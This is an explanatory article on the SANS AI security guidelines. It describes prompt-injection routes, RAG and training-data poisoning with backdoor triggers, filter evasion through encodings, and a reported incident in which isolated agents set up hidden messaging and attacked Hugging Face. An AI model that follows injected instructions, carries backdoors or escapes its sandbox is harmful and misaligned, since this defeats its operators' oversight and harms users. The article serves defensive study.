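# Rob T. Lee and the SANS Critical AI Security Guidelines (2025)

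## What the guidelines are and why SANS wrote them

The SANS Critical AI Security Guidelines are a free document on how organisations can secure the AI systems they deploy. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research body, published version 1.0 in March 2025 and version 1.1, a fifteen-page draft, in April. By its own count in *Cybersecurity Training, Degrees and Resources*, SANS offers more than 60 courses and trains over 40,000 security professionals a year.

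Rob T. Lee, then Chief of Research at SANS, led the work. Lee came to AI from digital forensics and incident response, the trade of working out what an intruder did in a network and getting the intruder out. He started as a US Air Force officer in the service's first information warfare unit, according to SANS Institute's *Rob T. Lee*, then served with the NSA and the CIA and directed threat intelligence and threat hunting at the security company Mandiant. By September 2025 he was also Chief AI Officer of SANS. In November 2026 Dragos (2026), a company that secures industrial control systems, announced that he had joined it in the same role. (Its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, is a different person.)

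### A company chatbot and its weak points

In *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.1*, Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that answers questions from employees and customers, where employees are allowed to see more than customers. Most of the terms in the guidelines apply to this small example.

Suppose the company sells kitchen appliances. Its chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to an input. The LLM's behaviour depends on its model parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output, and each customer question requires it at least once.

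The company's returns policy wasn't in the model's training data, so the company supplies the relevant text with each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Beforehand, software cuts the company's documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a vector database. When a customer asks whether an opened kettle can go back, the software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. These may include a paragraph on used appliances that never mentions kettles. The software then combines the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions ("be polite, discuss only our products"), the passages, and the question, in that order, into a single input. The model uses this input to produce an answer.

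The company may also let the model look up an order or issue a refund through other programs. The chatbot is then an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools.

Most security problems specific to LLMs arise because the developer's instructions, the company's documents and a stranger's question are combined into one text before they reach the model, and nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from other content. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the input arrives inside a document or web page that the model reads. In *Own AI Securely with SANS*, Lee describes a case from February 2025 in which the title of a calendar invitation contained a hidden prompt. When Google's Gemini assistant processed the invitation, it operated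 smart-home appliances without any action by the user.

An attacker has several ways into the appliance company's chatbot:

| Part of the chatbot | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|
| The question box | Type a prompt injection, for instance an order to ignore the system prompt and print the staff discount rules |
| The source documents | Plant instructions in a file that the company will add to its store, such as a supplier's manual |
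| The vector database | Rewrite the returns paragraph so that customers get false answers, or copy passages meant for staff |
| The system prompt | Read it for business rules and confidential details that a developer left in it |
| The model parameters | Alter or replace the model, or steal a copy and search it for weaknesses in private |
| The tools | Steer the agent into paying a refund that nobody is owed |
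| The programming interface | Send automated requests in bulk |

Several of these rows involve least privilege, an old security principle that gives each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. If the software searches only public passages when a customer asks a question, an injected request for the staff discount rules fails because the rules never reach the model. Similarly, an attacker cannot persuade an agent to pay a refund if it can only look up orders. The model may still obey the injected instruction, but the attacker gains less. Least privilege does little to prevent wrong answers drawn from text that everyone may read.

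### The launch in spring 2025

Before releasing the guidelines, SANS ran an AI Cybersecurity Hackathon from 15 February to 15 March 2025, as CDO Magazine reported. It asked security professionals, developers and students to build open-source tools for securing AI. SANS described the hackathon as directly aligned with the guidelines and planned to show the winning tools at the SANS AI Summit in Denver. CXO Insight Middle East carried the announcement of version 1.0 on 28 March in *SANS Institute leads coordinated effort to secure AI* (2025). Lee had a twenty-minute slot to release the guidelines on 31 March, the first morning of the summit, according to the SANS Institute agenda. Since the contest closed two weeks before the guidelines came out, the entrants could have had at most a draft or an outline.

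SANS Institute posted version 1.1 of its *SANS AI Critical Security Guidelines* (2025) to a public repository in April and invited outside corrections to what it called a "living document".

In the SANS Institute announcement, Lee said SANS wrote the guidelines because organisations were deploying LLMs, RAG and autonomous agents "faster than they can secure them". He said they were for the analysts and leaders who had to protect those systems straight away. His claim about deployment is plausible, but the announcement gives no figures to support it, and SANS has a commercial interest in it because it sells security courses.

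Lee later cited a Gartner survey from March 2025 in *Own AI Securely*, which SANS published that September. He reported that only 27% of chief information security officers had mapped their organisation's AI controls to an established security framework. (A control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects a security failure.) The figure has since become part of the case for the guidelines, but it does not appear in the source Lee linked, a press release of 3 March in which Gartner (2025) announced six cybersecurity trends. The survey results in that release concern machine identities and the number of security tools that large companies use. Gartner may have published the figure elsewhere, but for now it is best treated as SANS's report of a Gartner finding. The figure also doesn't measure how strong the controls are, since a company can map weak controls to a framework or have strong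 ones it hasn't mapped.

Other surveys give Lee's claim firmer support. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 about the previous twelve months: 29% reported an attack on their organisation's generative AI infrastructure, and 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt. By their own account, attacks were already common when the guidelines appeared.

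More than a year later, AI policies were more common than many of the defences. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports on 113 security chiefs, of whom 66% had a dedicated AI policy and 61% were aligning to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Only 31% logged and monitored prompts, 19% had defences against prompt injection, and 15% filtered the model's output. The 61% is not directly comparable to the earlier 27%, since "aligning to" a framework is looser than having mapped one's controls to it.

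Bromiley (2026) found another kind of gap in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*. In that survey, 50% of security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. The sample of leaders was small, at 57 people to the practitioners' 536 (SANS Institute, 2026). Even so, Bromiley argues persuasively that either some of these programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal".

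Abugharbia and colleagues write in the version 1.1 draft that many organisations are adopting AI slowly, choosing by risk where it would help most. This seems at odds with the urgency of the announcement. Both can be true, because even a company that adopts AI slowly can move too fast for a security team that has never dealt with an LLM. But the announcement seems better suited to companies that have already deployed too much AI, and the draft to companies that still have time to plan.

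### Six control areas and their reader

Version 1.1 sorts its controls into six control areas:

- Access controls: who and what may reach or change the model, its data and its inference.
- Data protection: keeping training data sound, and sensitive data out of training and prompts.
- Deployment strategies: where the model runs, where it came from, and which limits belong outside it.
- Inference security: checks on what goes into the model and what comes out, including guardrails, the rules or filters meant to stop certain content.
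- Monitoring: records of prompts, outputs and refusals, and a watch for changes in behaviour.
- Governance, risk and compliance: who decides on AI use, how the organisation tests its systems, and which laws apply.

The division into areas is not fixed. In *Own AI Securely*, Lee counts governance as the sixth area in one passage and "Model Security" in another. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2025) has eight areas.

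The intended reader works in an organisation that deploys AI, usually with a model that someone else trained. This is clear from the questions Abugharbia and colleagues raise in version 1.1, such as whether the provider will keep your data, who can read its logs, whether a model from a public site such as Hugging Face is safe to unpack, and what a programmer's AI assistant might expose. The guidelines also cover companies that train their own models, for instance to decide whether some activity is malicious. They offer much less to a laboratory training a frontier model. They include advice on guarding model files and training data, but nothing on testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release.

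Abugharbia and colleagues also described their recommendations as "point-in-time". While they were editing, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot and the Stargate project to build AI infrastructure emerged in the United States, which they took as a sign of how fast the field moves. As of late 2026, the advice on least privilege has aged better than the passages that name particular models, products and laws.

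### Lee's part and the group's

Accounts of who wrote the guidelines differ. SANS's profile of Lee says he "led development", while the speaker biography in RSA Conference's *Rob T Lee* describes him as the author. Matt Bromiley's biography in the 2026 survey report calls Bromiley "lead author". Version 1.1 lists 21 contributing authors alphabetically, with Lee tenth, and doesn't indicate who wrote which passage.

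Lee most likely directed the project and spoke for it in public, while Bromiley did much of the drafting or editing. The repository's instructions to contributors offer a little more support for this, since they use Bromiley's surname in their sample file branch. This evidence doesn't show who wrote a given recommendation, so it is safer to credit the group, except where Lee repeats a point under his own name.

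In *Securing AI in 2025*, his summary of version 1.1, Lee tells organisations to start with non-critical systems and to prepare an AI incident response plan. The draft does not spell out either step. Given Lee's career, it is a little surprising that a text he led leaves out the response plan.

Of the 21 people on the list, only Lee is listed under SANS, although several others teach there. At least eight work for companies that sell security products or services: Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Prophet Security, Knostic, and two people each from HiddenLayer and Binary Defense. Others come from SAP, Verizon and the US Congress. The group knows from daily work how systems fail, but some of its members also earn their living from worries about AI security.

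SANS's rules for outside contributions forbid product promotion and warn contributors that "the paper cannot reference you". Version 1.1 falls slightly short of that standard because one footnote links to HiddenLayer's own write-up on backdoors in models, but the lapse is minor because the write-up is technical research that supports the point. More significantly, the guidelines warn that guardrails, which several companies sell, fail. They recommend keeping from the model any information it should never disclose, which gives vendors little to sell.

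## Controls on access, data and deployment

Version 1.1 of the guidelines starts with the risks that someone could replace a model or rewrite the documents it reads. Keeping secrets away from the model helps only if nobody can do either.

### Model parameters and the vector database

Abugharbia and colleagues illustrate model tampering with an "auditor" agent, a model that checks other models' answers and blocks inappropriate ones. An attacker who tampers with the auditor or its prompt can make it approve everything, so the other agents' worst answers reach the user even though those agents may be working as designed. A tampered model that classifies network activity as malicious or harmless fails in the same way, and the failure is hard to notice because a missed attack looks the same as no attack.

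The main defence is least privilege with accountability, which means that few people can alter the model files and the company can tell which of them did. Version 1.1 adds three technical layers. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored model, so a thief who copies the disk gets nothing usable. Runtime obfuscation makes the model harder to extract from a running program. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor, keeps the model unreadable to other software on the same machine.

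These layers work much better against thieves than against someone with valid credentials. If an attacker steals the password of an engineer who may update the auditor, the system will decrypt the model for the attacker. The layers also don't help if the model was already compromised when it arrived. Version 1.3 repeats the advice and, in a passage on incident response, adds cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes when the file changes. Comparing hashes periodically would therefore reveal a swapped auditor, unless the attacker can also edit the stored hashes.

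Rewriting the returns paragraph in the appliance company's vector database is easier than altering the chatbot's model and could do as much damage. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five malicious documents per targeted question.

Version 1.1 calls for least privilege on both reading from the store and writing to it. The chatbot only needs to read the store, while the employee who uploads manuals needs to write to one part of it. The other measures are a secure upload process, a log of changes, checks for unauthorised edits, encryption, and digital signatures on documents or individual passages. A signature lets the software verify that a passage hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the passage is true or harmless. If an employee signs a supplier's manual that contains hidden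 instructions, the signature will still be valid.

Abugharbia and colleagues left encryption and signing out of this part of the guidelines in version 1.3 and gave no reason. Encryption is routine, and most security teams would ask for it anyway. Signing individual passages is unusual, so fewer readers will think of it unless the guidelines mention it.

### Poisoned training data

Version 1.1 warns that someone with access to training data can corrupt it, but gives hardly any procedure for dealing with this. A model trained to spot intrusions may then learn to overlook the intruder. Version 1.3 adds that companies should validate and clean the data, though research published since version 1.1 suggests that this is difficult.

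In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input sets it off. In this case, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

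The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

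The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This result is more important for most readers of the guidelines, because fine-tuning is the training they are likely to do themselves. A company that fine-tunes on customer emails can't rely on a large number of clean emails to protect the model from a few hundred poisoned ones.

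Producing gibberish does limited harm, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text of three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

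The backdoor survived, and its success rate depended on the trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in the material the agent read. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts.

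In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that an outsider could get text into a training set by posting comments on public web pages. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages to avoid poisoning real data. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

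At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set must try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used comes to about half a million documents, which would require trying nearly 400 million pages. The 250-document attack is therefore realistic, but the dangerous attack looks laborious at the 0.1% level, at least through comments alone.

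A company that buys its model can't inspect the original training data. Hu and colleagues argue that the practical defence is controlling what the deployed agent does, through isolation, least privilege and human approval of risky commands. If they are right, the access controls in the guidelines protect against poisoning better than the advice on training data does.

### Keeping sensitive data out of the model

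Version 1.1 tells companies to remove or anonymise sensitive data before giving it to an LLM, and to keep confidential material out of prompts. Someone who gets hold of stored prompts can learn a company's internal processes and decision rules, as well as its customers' details.

Anonymising removes names and account numbers, but a confidential pay policy may contain neither. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, point out that a model fine-tuned on several departments' files can reveal their contents to anyone allowed to use it, even if it only paraphrases. They propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Under this rule, if the appliance company fine-tunes its chatbot on the staff discount rules, it can no longer offer that chatbot to customers. The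 drawback is that a model for everyone can be fine-tuned only on documents that everyone may read.

Bhatt and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product built on this idea, but their argument doesn't depend on the product. Neither version 1.1 nor version 1.3 includes such a rule, and adding one would be useful.

Version 1.3 does add several techniques for limiting or disguising data, along with adversarial training, which protects the model's behaviour rather than the data:

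| Technique | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Gives the model only the data its task needs | The data that the task does need |
| Data distortion | Alters the input to hide sensitive details while keeping it useful | Details that a reader can work out from the rest |
| Differential privacy | Adds measured random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result | Facts that appear in many records |
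| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with invented ones that have similar statistical patterns | Patterns that are themselves confidential |
| Federated learning | Trains a model across several datasets without collecting them in one place | Information that leaks through the shared model updates |
| Adversarial training | Adds examples of attacks to the training data so that the model learns to handle them | Attacks unlike those examples |

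Differential privacy is the only one of these with a formal guarantee. Under the standard definition, if two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any given result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, where ε (epsilon) measures how much can leak. With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.6, so the result reveals little about any one customer. But the limit weakens as related records accumulate. If twenty emails discuss a pay policy, the exponent becomes 20 × 0.5 and the factor is about 22,000, which gives the policy almost no protection. Bhatt and colleagues argue that adding enough noise to cover the whole group would make the model perform too poorly to use.

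Adversarial training and the other engineering controls in version 1.3 are mainly for companies that train models. A customer of a hosted model can do little more than ask whether the provider uses them.

Anyone can follow one piece of this advice, which is to prefer smaller models where appropriate. Abugharbia and colleagues reason that a less complex model can have fewer openings for attack. The evidence from the poisoning studies is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' file-path test, attack success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over a rival, and found that the larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the results are a poor basis for a company's choice of model size.

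### Hosting, coding tools and public models

A company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data in-house, but it must supply the computing power and protect the model's parameters. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that such models may also reason less well than the best hosted ones. With a hosted model, the provider protects the parameters but receives the company's data.

Version 1.1 lists questions to settle in the contract:

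- Will the provider ever keep the data or use it to train or refine a model?
- If the provider promises not to, what stops its systems from logging the data as it arrives?
- How does the provider control those logs, how long does it store them, and who can read them?

Version 1.3 unfortunately drops the last line. A provider can keep a promise not to train on a customer's prompts and still store them for months in logs that its support staff can open. A good contract doesn't prevent a leak, but it gives the customer terms to enforce afterwards.

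Version 1.1 also suggested that a company whose data is already with a large cloud provider could use that provider's models "without additional data exposure". This claim was too strong, since a model service may create new logs, and version 1.3 omits it. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, predicts that large companies will combine the two approaches and host some models themselves. That seems likely, and these companies will need to decide which data may go to which model.

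The hosting question also applies to AI coding tools. A programmer who asks one for help may send it proprietary code, datasets or API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach other services). Both versions of the guidelines suggest considering tools that use only a local model. This keeps the code inside the organization but doesn't make the tool safe. A local assistant that can run commands could still contain the kind of backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, and anyone who copies a file still gets any key pasted into it.

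Public models from sites such as Hugging Face can be dangerous in two ways. Some file formats can run code as soon as a program opens them, so a file can be malicious even if the model inside it is harmless. The model itself can also contain a backdoor, which Abugharbia and colleagues call difficult, "if not impossible", to remove by fine-tuning.

The evidence on whether further training removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but three stages of clean training barely affected Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor. How a backdoor is planted evidently matters. A company that downloads a model doesn't know how any backdoor in it was planted, so it is sensible to assume that fine-tuning won't remove it.

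Version 1.1 recommends that companies attack every imported model themselves, a practice called red teaming, and put those that pass into an internal store for their developers. Scanning the package and opening it on an isolated machine can catch malicious code. Finding a backdoor is much harder because the testers don't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on ordinary shell tasks, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. A backdoored model could therefore pass a company's tests and enter its internal store.

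An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the datasets, models, code and dependencies in a system. A model registry tracks each model's versions from development to deployment and can restrict who changes them. If a public model turns out to have a backdoor, a company can use the AIBOM to find which products contain it and the registry to return to an earlier version. Neither record detects the backdoor, and the AIBOM will have gaps wherever a model's publisher hasn't disclosed the training data. Abugharbia and colleagues advise against sharing AIBOMs widely, since the details would help an attacker.

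Version 1.1 tells companies not to share models that they rely on for security decisions, because an attacker could study a copy in private. Version 1.3 corrects this advice by adding that an attacker can practise on an equivalent public model, if one exists, and use what works against the company's own. This is called a transfer attack. If a company built its fraud detector on a public model, withholding the finished detector gives little protection. Secrecy protects more when the model and its training data have no close public counterpart.

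### Access control outside the model

The most useful recommendation in the guidelines is to decide who may see what before any text reaches the model. Abugharbia and colleagues observe that many companies instead put much effort into prompts that tell the model what to withhold, and they call such controls error-prone and often easy to subvert.

Suppose a customer asks the appliance company's chatbot how to get money off a kettle. Ten passages in the vector database match the question. Six describe public offers, and four explain the staff discount.

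A system prompt that forbids disclosure still leaves all ten passages in the model's context. The model must infer, only from the text it is given, which passages are confidential and whether the person asking is entitled to them. The customer can claim to work in the Leeds branch, or order the model to print everything above the question. Even if the model refuses most such attempts, one may succeed.

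When the software filters passages at retrieval, it takes the customer's status from the login and treats an anonymous visitor as a customer. It checks that status against an access control list (ACL), which records who may read each passage. The model receives six passages but not the four meant for staff, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal those four.

Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, ran a similar comparison. In one set-up, the prompt told the model which details to keep secret. In the other, a separate model removed those details before the main model saw the text. They scored each answer by the share of relevant secrecy rules it respected:

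| Method | Ordinary question | Question with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Details removed beforehand | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The safer method lowered the completeness score for answers to ordinary questions from 0.69 to 0.60. The test used invented articles and two small models, and a stronger model might follow the secrecy rules better. A model also did the removing, and it missed some details. The guidelines recommend an ACL, which doesn't depend on a model's reading of the text, so the experiment supports the principle but didn't test that exact control.

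Better training for the main model doesn't solve the problem either. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that had to apply role-based permissions to database questions, and found that the ones that leaked less information often refused people entitled to an answer.

Abugharbia and colleagues mention fewer invented answers as a second benefit. Retrieval in general could plausibly have this effect because it gives the model a text to work from, but that is no reason to expect much from the ACLs themselves, which only remove passages.

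Filtering fails when the labels are wrong. If someone marks one of the four staff passages as public, the model receives seven passages, and no later step will catch the error. Labels also become outdated when an employee changes jobs and the vector database keeps the old permissions. *Permit* (2026) adds that a model can combine or infer information from passages that are each permitted. For example, six public offers might together reveal the company's profit margin.

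An ACL also fails when an agent searches with broader rights than its user. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent needs access for administrative work. If the software checks the agent's rights instead of the employee's, the ACL allows the search and the employee gets the salaries.

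Delegation between agents can hide an access-control mistake. In a test case in *EAIR* (2026), an assistant with access only to a public staff directory has to ask a specialist agent that can read full records. A check on the assistant alone would find nothing wrong, because it has almost no privileges. The check also needs to cover whether the request to the specialist includes the original user's identity.

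The remedy is for the agent to search with the user's permissions. In a design from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the agent exchanges the user's login for a temporary token that carries only that user's permissions, and the outside system returns only the records that user may see. This is not enough when other people will read the result. Bhatt and colleagues describe Alice using an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, whose email contains hidden instructions. The assistant could fetch anything Alice can read and hide it in the reply in coded form, which Alice could miss when she checks the draft. They would therefore let the assistant use only documents that both Alice and Bob may read.

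SANS followed up in 2026 with a chapter on AI agents, written with AWS. In *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Pogorelec (2026) reports the chapter's central rule: "The model is never the control." Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS, who led the writing, want companies to limit each search to the user's permissions and filter the results before they reach the model. An agent shouldn't be able to open a record that its user can't open in the ordinary application.

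This restates the 2025 advice more firmly and specifies whose rights apply. Versions 1.1 and 1.3 recommended only that readers "consider" ACLs in the retrieval system. The new rule also exposes a weakness in the auditor example. An auditor agent is a model acting as a control, so it shouldn't be the last check on a serious action, even if nobody has tampered with it.

The chapter also covers agents. AWS's *Agentic security* summarises its advice that every agent should have its own identity, with temporary and narrowly limited credentials. An agent with its own identity can still search on a user's behalf. Its identity shows which program acted, and the user's permissions determine what it may read. AWS sells services for this, but companies can apply the principle with other tools. SANS's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations surveyed that year ran agents that required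 their own credentials. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents had broader rights than their users.

Indirect prompt injection is still possible when labels and access rights are correct. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that an attacker can plant instructions in a document that everyone is allowed to read. If one of the six public passages about kettles contains such an instruction, the filter will pass it to the model along with the other five.

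## Controls on running systems, monitoring and governance

A check around the model can stop a poisoned passage from doing harm even if everyone is allowed to read that passage. These checks make up inference security, the fourth control area in version 1.1. Abugharbia and colleagues want several checks on every request because they expect each one to fail sometimes.

### One question through the layers

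Suppose a customer asks the appliance company's chatbot whether an opened kettle can go back. One of the matching passages comes from a supplier's manual in which someone has planted an instruction to refund every order. The recommended layers would handle the question roughly in this order:

1. Authentication: a public chatbot needs no customer login, but an internal one does. Version 1.3 adds that the website must identify itself to the AI system behind it, so that outsiders can't send requests straight to the model.
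2. Rate limit: the software restricts how many requests each source can send, and how quickly.
3. Input filter: the software looks for signs of prompt injection in the customer's question, finds none and lets it through.
4. Second check: the software adds the retrieved passages and checks the combined text. Only now can it notice the planted instruction.
5. Separation: labels show the model which text came from the user and which from the system.
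6. Output filter: the software checks the answer before the customer sees it. It also checks anything the model sends to another program, such as a request for a refund.

Abugharbia and colleagues suggest keeping user text separate from "system-generated context" to reduce indirect prompt injection. But the system itself adds the manual to the model's context, so a developer who followed this wording literally could label the instruction planted in the manual as trusted. Retrieved passages therefore need their own label.

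Rate limits are also weaker on a public chatbot with no login, because the company can count requests only by identifiers such as network addresses, and one person can use several.

### Why the filters fail

The guidelines use "guardrail" for controls that fail in different ways. A rule in the system prompt is more text for the model to interpret. A keyword search gives the same result every time, but it misses anything its author didn't foresee. A second LLM that looks for trickery can recognise a rephrased attack, but an attacker may fool it too.

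Abugharbia and colleagues call system prompts a temporary and incomplete measure. A developer can change one in minutes, which helps when a chatbot starts giving bad answers, but there is no guarantee that the model will follow it. They therefore advise against giving the model access to information it should never disclose or the ability to perform actions it should never take.

Other languages, images and encodings weaken filters because an LLM can usually read more forms of text than the filter can. Developers tend to concentrate safety training on the main language of the training data, so protection may be weaker in other languages. A text filter can't read words inside a picture, and it can miss text in an encoding such as Morse code, which replaces ordinary characters with other symbols. Abugharbia and colleagues found in their tests that even small models often decoded encoded text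 without being told to.

A company can reduce this problem by accepting fewer kinds of input. The appliance company might turn off image uploads, although customers could then no longer send a photo of a cracked kettle. Version 1.3 lists these points under engineering controls for model developers, which is odd because any company that deploys a chatbot can limit the inputs it accepts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) supports the warning about guardrails. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The tests assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the results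 apply more to determined attackers than to casual users.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested set-ups much closer to the layers in the guidelines. They put three secrets in a system prompt and ran an automated attacker against it. Used on its own, every defence that relied on a model suffered a severe leak within 300 rounds of ten attempts. Set-ups with a fixed output filter, which blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

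That perfect score partly reflects how the researchers counted leaks. They counted one only when an answer exactly repeated a secret or a run of words from the prompt, and the filter blocked almost the same thing. An altered secret could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Most of the team also works for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

Another of their results is better evidence for layering. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but none leaked a secret. Defences that fail on their own can evidently make an attack much harder when used together.

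Model developers have reduced the risk too. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic describes a test with 40 coding scenarios and 200 injection attempts on each. Checks on incoming text cut the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. The automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios, which made the test harder.

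At least one attempt succeeded in 45% of the scenarios. If every attempt had the same 2.05% chance of success, that figure would have been about 98%. The successes were therefore concentrated in some scenarios, so the average is a poor guide to how a company's weakest task would fare.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A company choosing controls now is right to assume that general prevention is impossible, although a future design might achieve it by keeping instructions and data apart.

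Stricter filtering can also make the chatbot worse at ordinary tasks. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can avoid following an injected instruction either by treating it as data or by silently dropping it. Suppose an employee asks for a translation of an email containing the sentence "Send the invoice by Friday". A model that omits the sentence looks secure on most tests even though its translation is wrong.

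### Agents and their tools

If a chatbot can also issue refunds, a successful injection costs money. Abugharbia and colleagues expanded their advice on agents in version 1.3, and most of it translates easily to the appliance company:

- Limited functions: the agent can look up an order and request a refund, but not change prices.
- Sandboxing: any code the agent runs stays in an environment cut off from the company's other computers.
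- Allowlists: software permits only listed actions and rejects the rest, for instance a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order.
- Escalation: a refund above £50 waits for a person to approve it.

The guidelines suggest that agents escalate when their confidence falls below a threshold. This is the weakest part of the advice, because an agent that has accepted an attacker's instruction may be entirely confident. A limit based on the action, such as the £50 limit above, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

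Sandboxing can fail even when each agent has few permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the messaging to a service from which the agents installed software packages, where the minimal permissions for installing packages also let them leave messages. Before giving agents access to a service, a company should check what else they can do with it, especially whether one agent can write something that another will read.

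Both versions of the guidelines also advise against giving an agent several tools. Few useful agents in 2026 would meet that standard. A coding agent, for example, typically reads files, edits them and runs commands. SANS itself promotes Protocol SIFT, a free framework that connects agents to more than 200 tools for investigating security incidents, although SANS calls it a proof of concept.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. One tool that can run any command may do more damage than twenty that each look up one kind of record. Anthropic offers a better criterion, which is that an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

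Under that criterion, the agent that reads customers' emails shouldn't control refunds. It could pass an order number and a reason code to ordinary software, which would check that the order belongs to the customer and apply the refund rules. An instruction hidden in an email won't fit into those two fields. The company can use as many tools as it needs, as long as no single agent has a dangerous combination of them.

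Human approval is also becoming less common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by default to block potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic pairs this with the checks on incoming text, so an attack has to defeat both. This is reasonable for hundreds of small actions, but it conflicts with the rule in SANS's 2026 chapter with AWS that a model should never be the control. A fixed rule or a person is safer for irreversible payments or deletions.

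### Logs, refusals and drift

Abugharbia and colleagues recommend logging prompts and outputs for sensitive work, partly so that a company can prove what its AI told someone. They also recommend tracking refusals and watching for drift, a change over time in the model's behaviour or in the data it receives. Version 1.3 has a separate passage on drift, which version 1.1 only mentions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot normally refuses 20 of every 1,000 requests, and one day it refuses 60 of 1,000. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of random variation, is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The increase of 40 is about nine standard deviations, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

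The cause of the rise in refusals is still unknown. An attacker may be probing the chatbot, the provider may have updated the model, or a new product's name may be triggering a filter. One customer sending the same forbidden question forty times would produce the same rise, since those requests aren't independent. To find the cause, staff have to break the refusals down by user, topic and model version.

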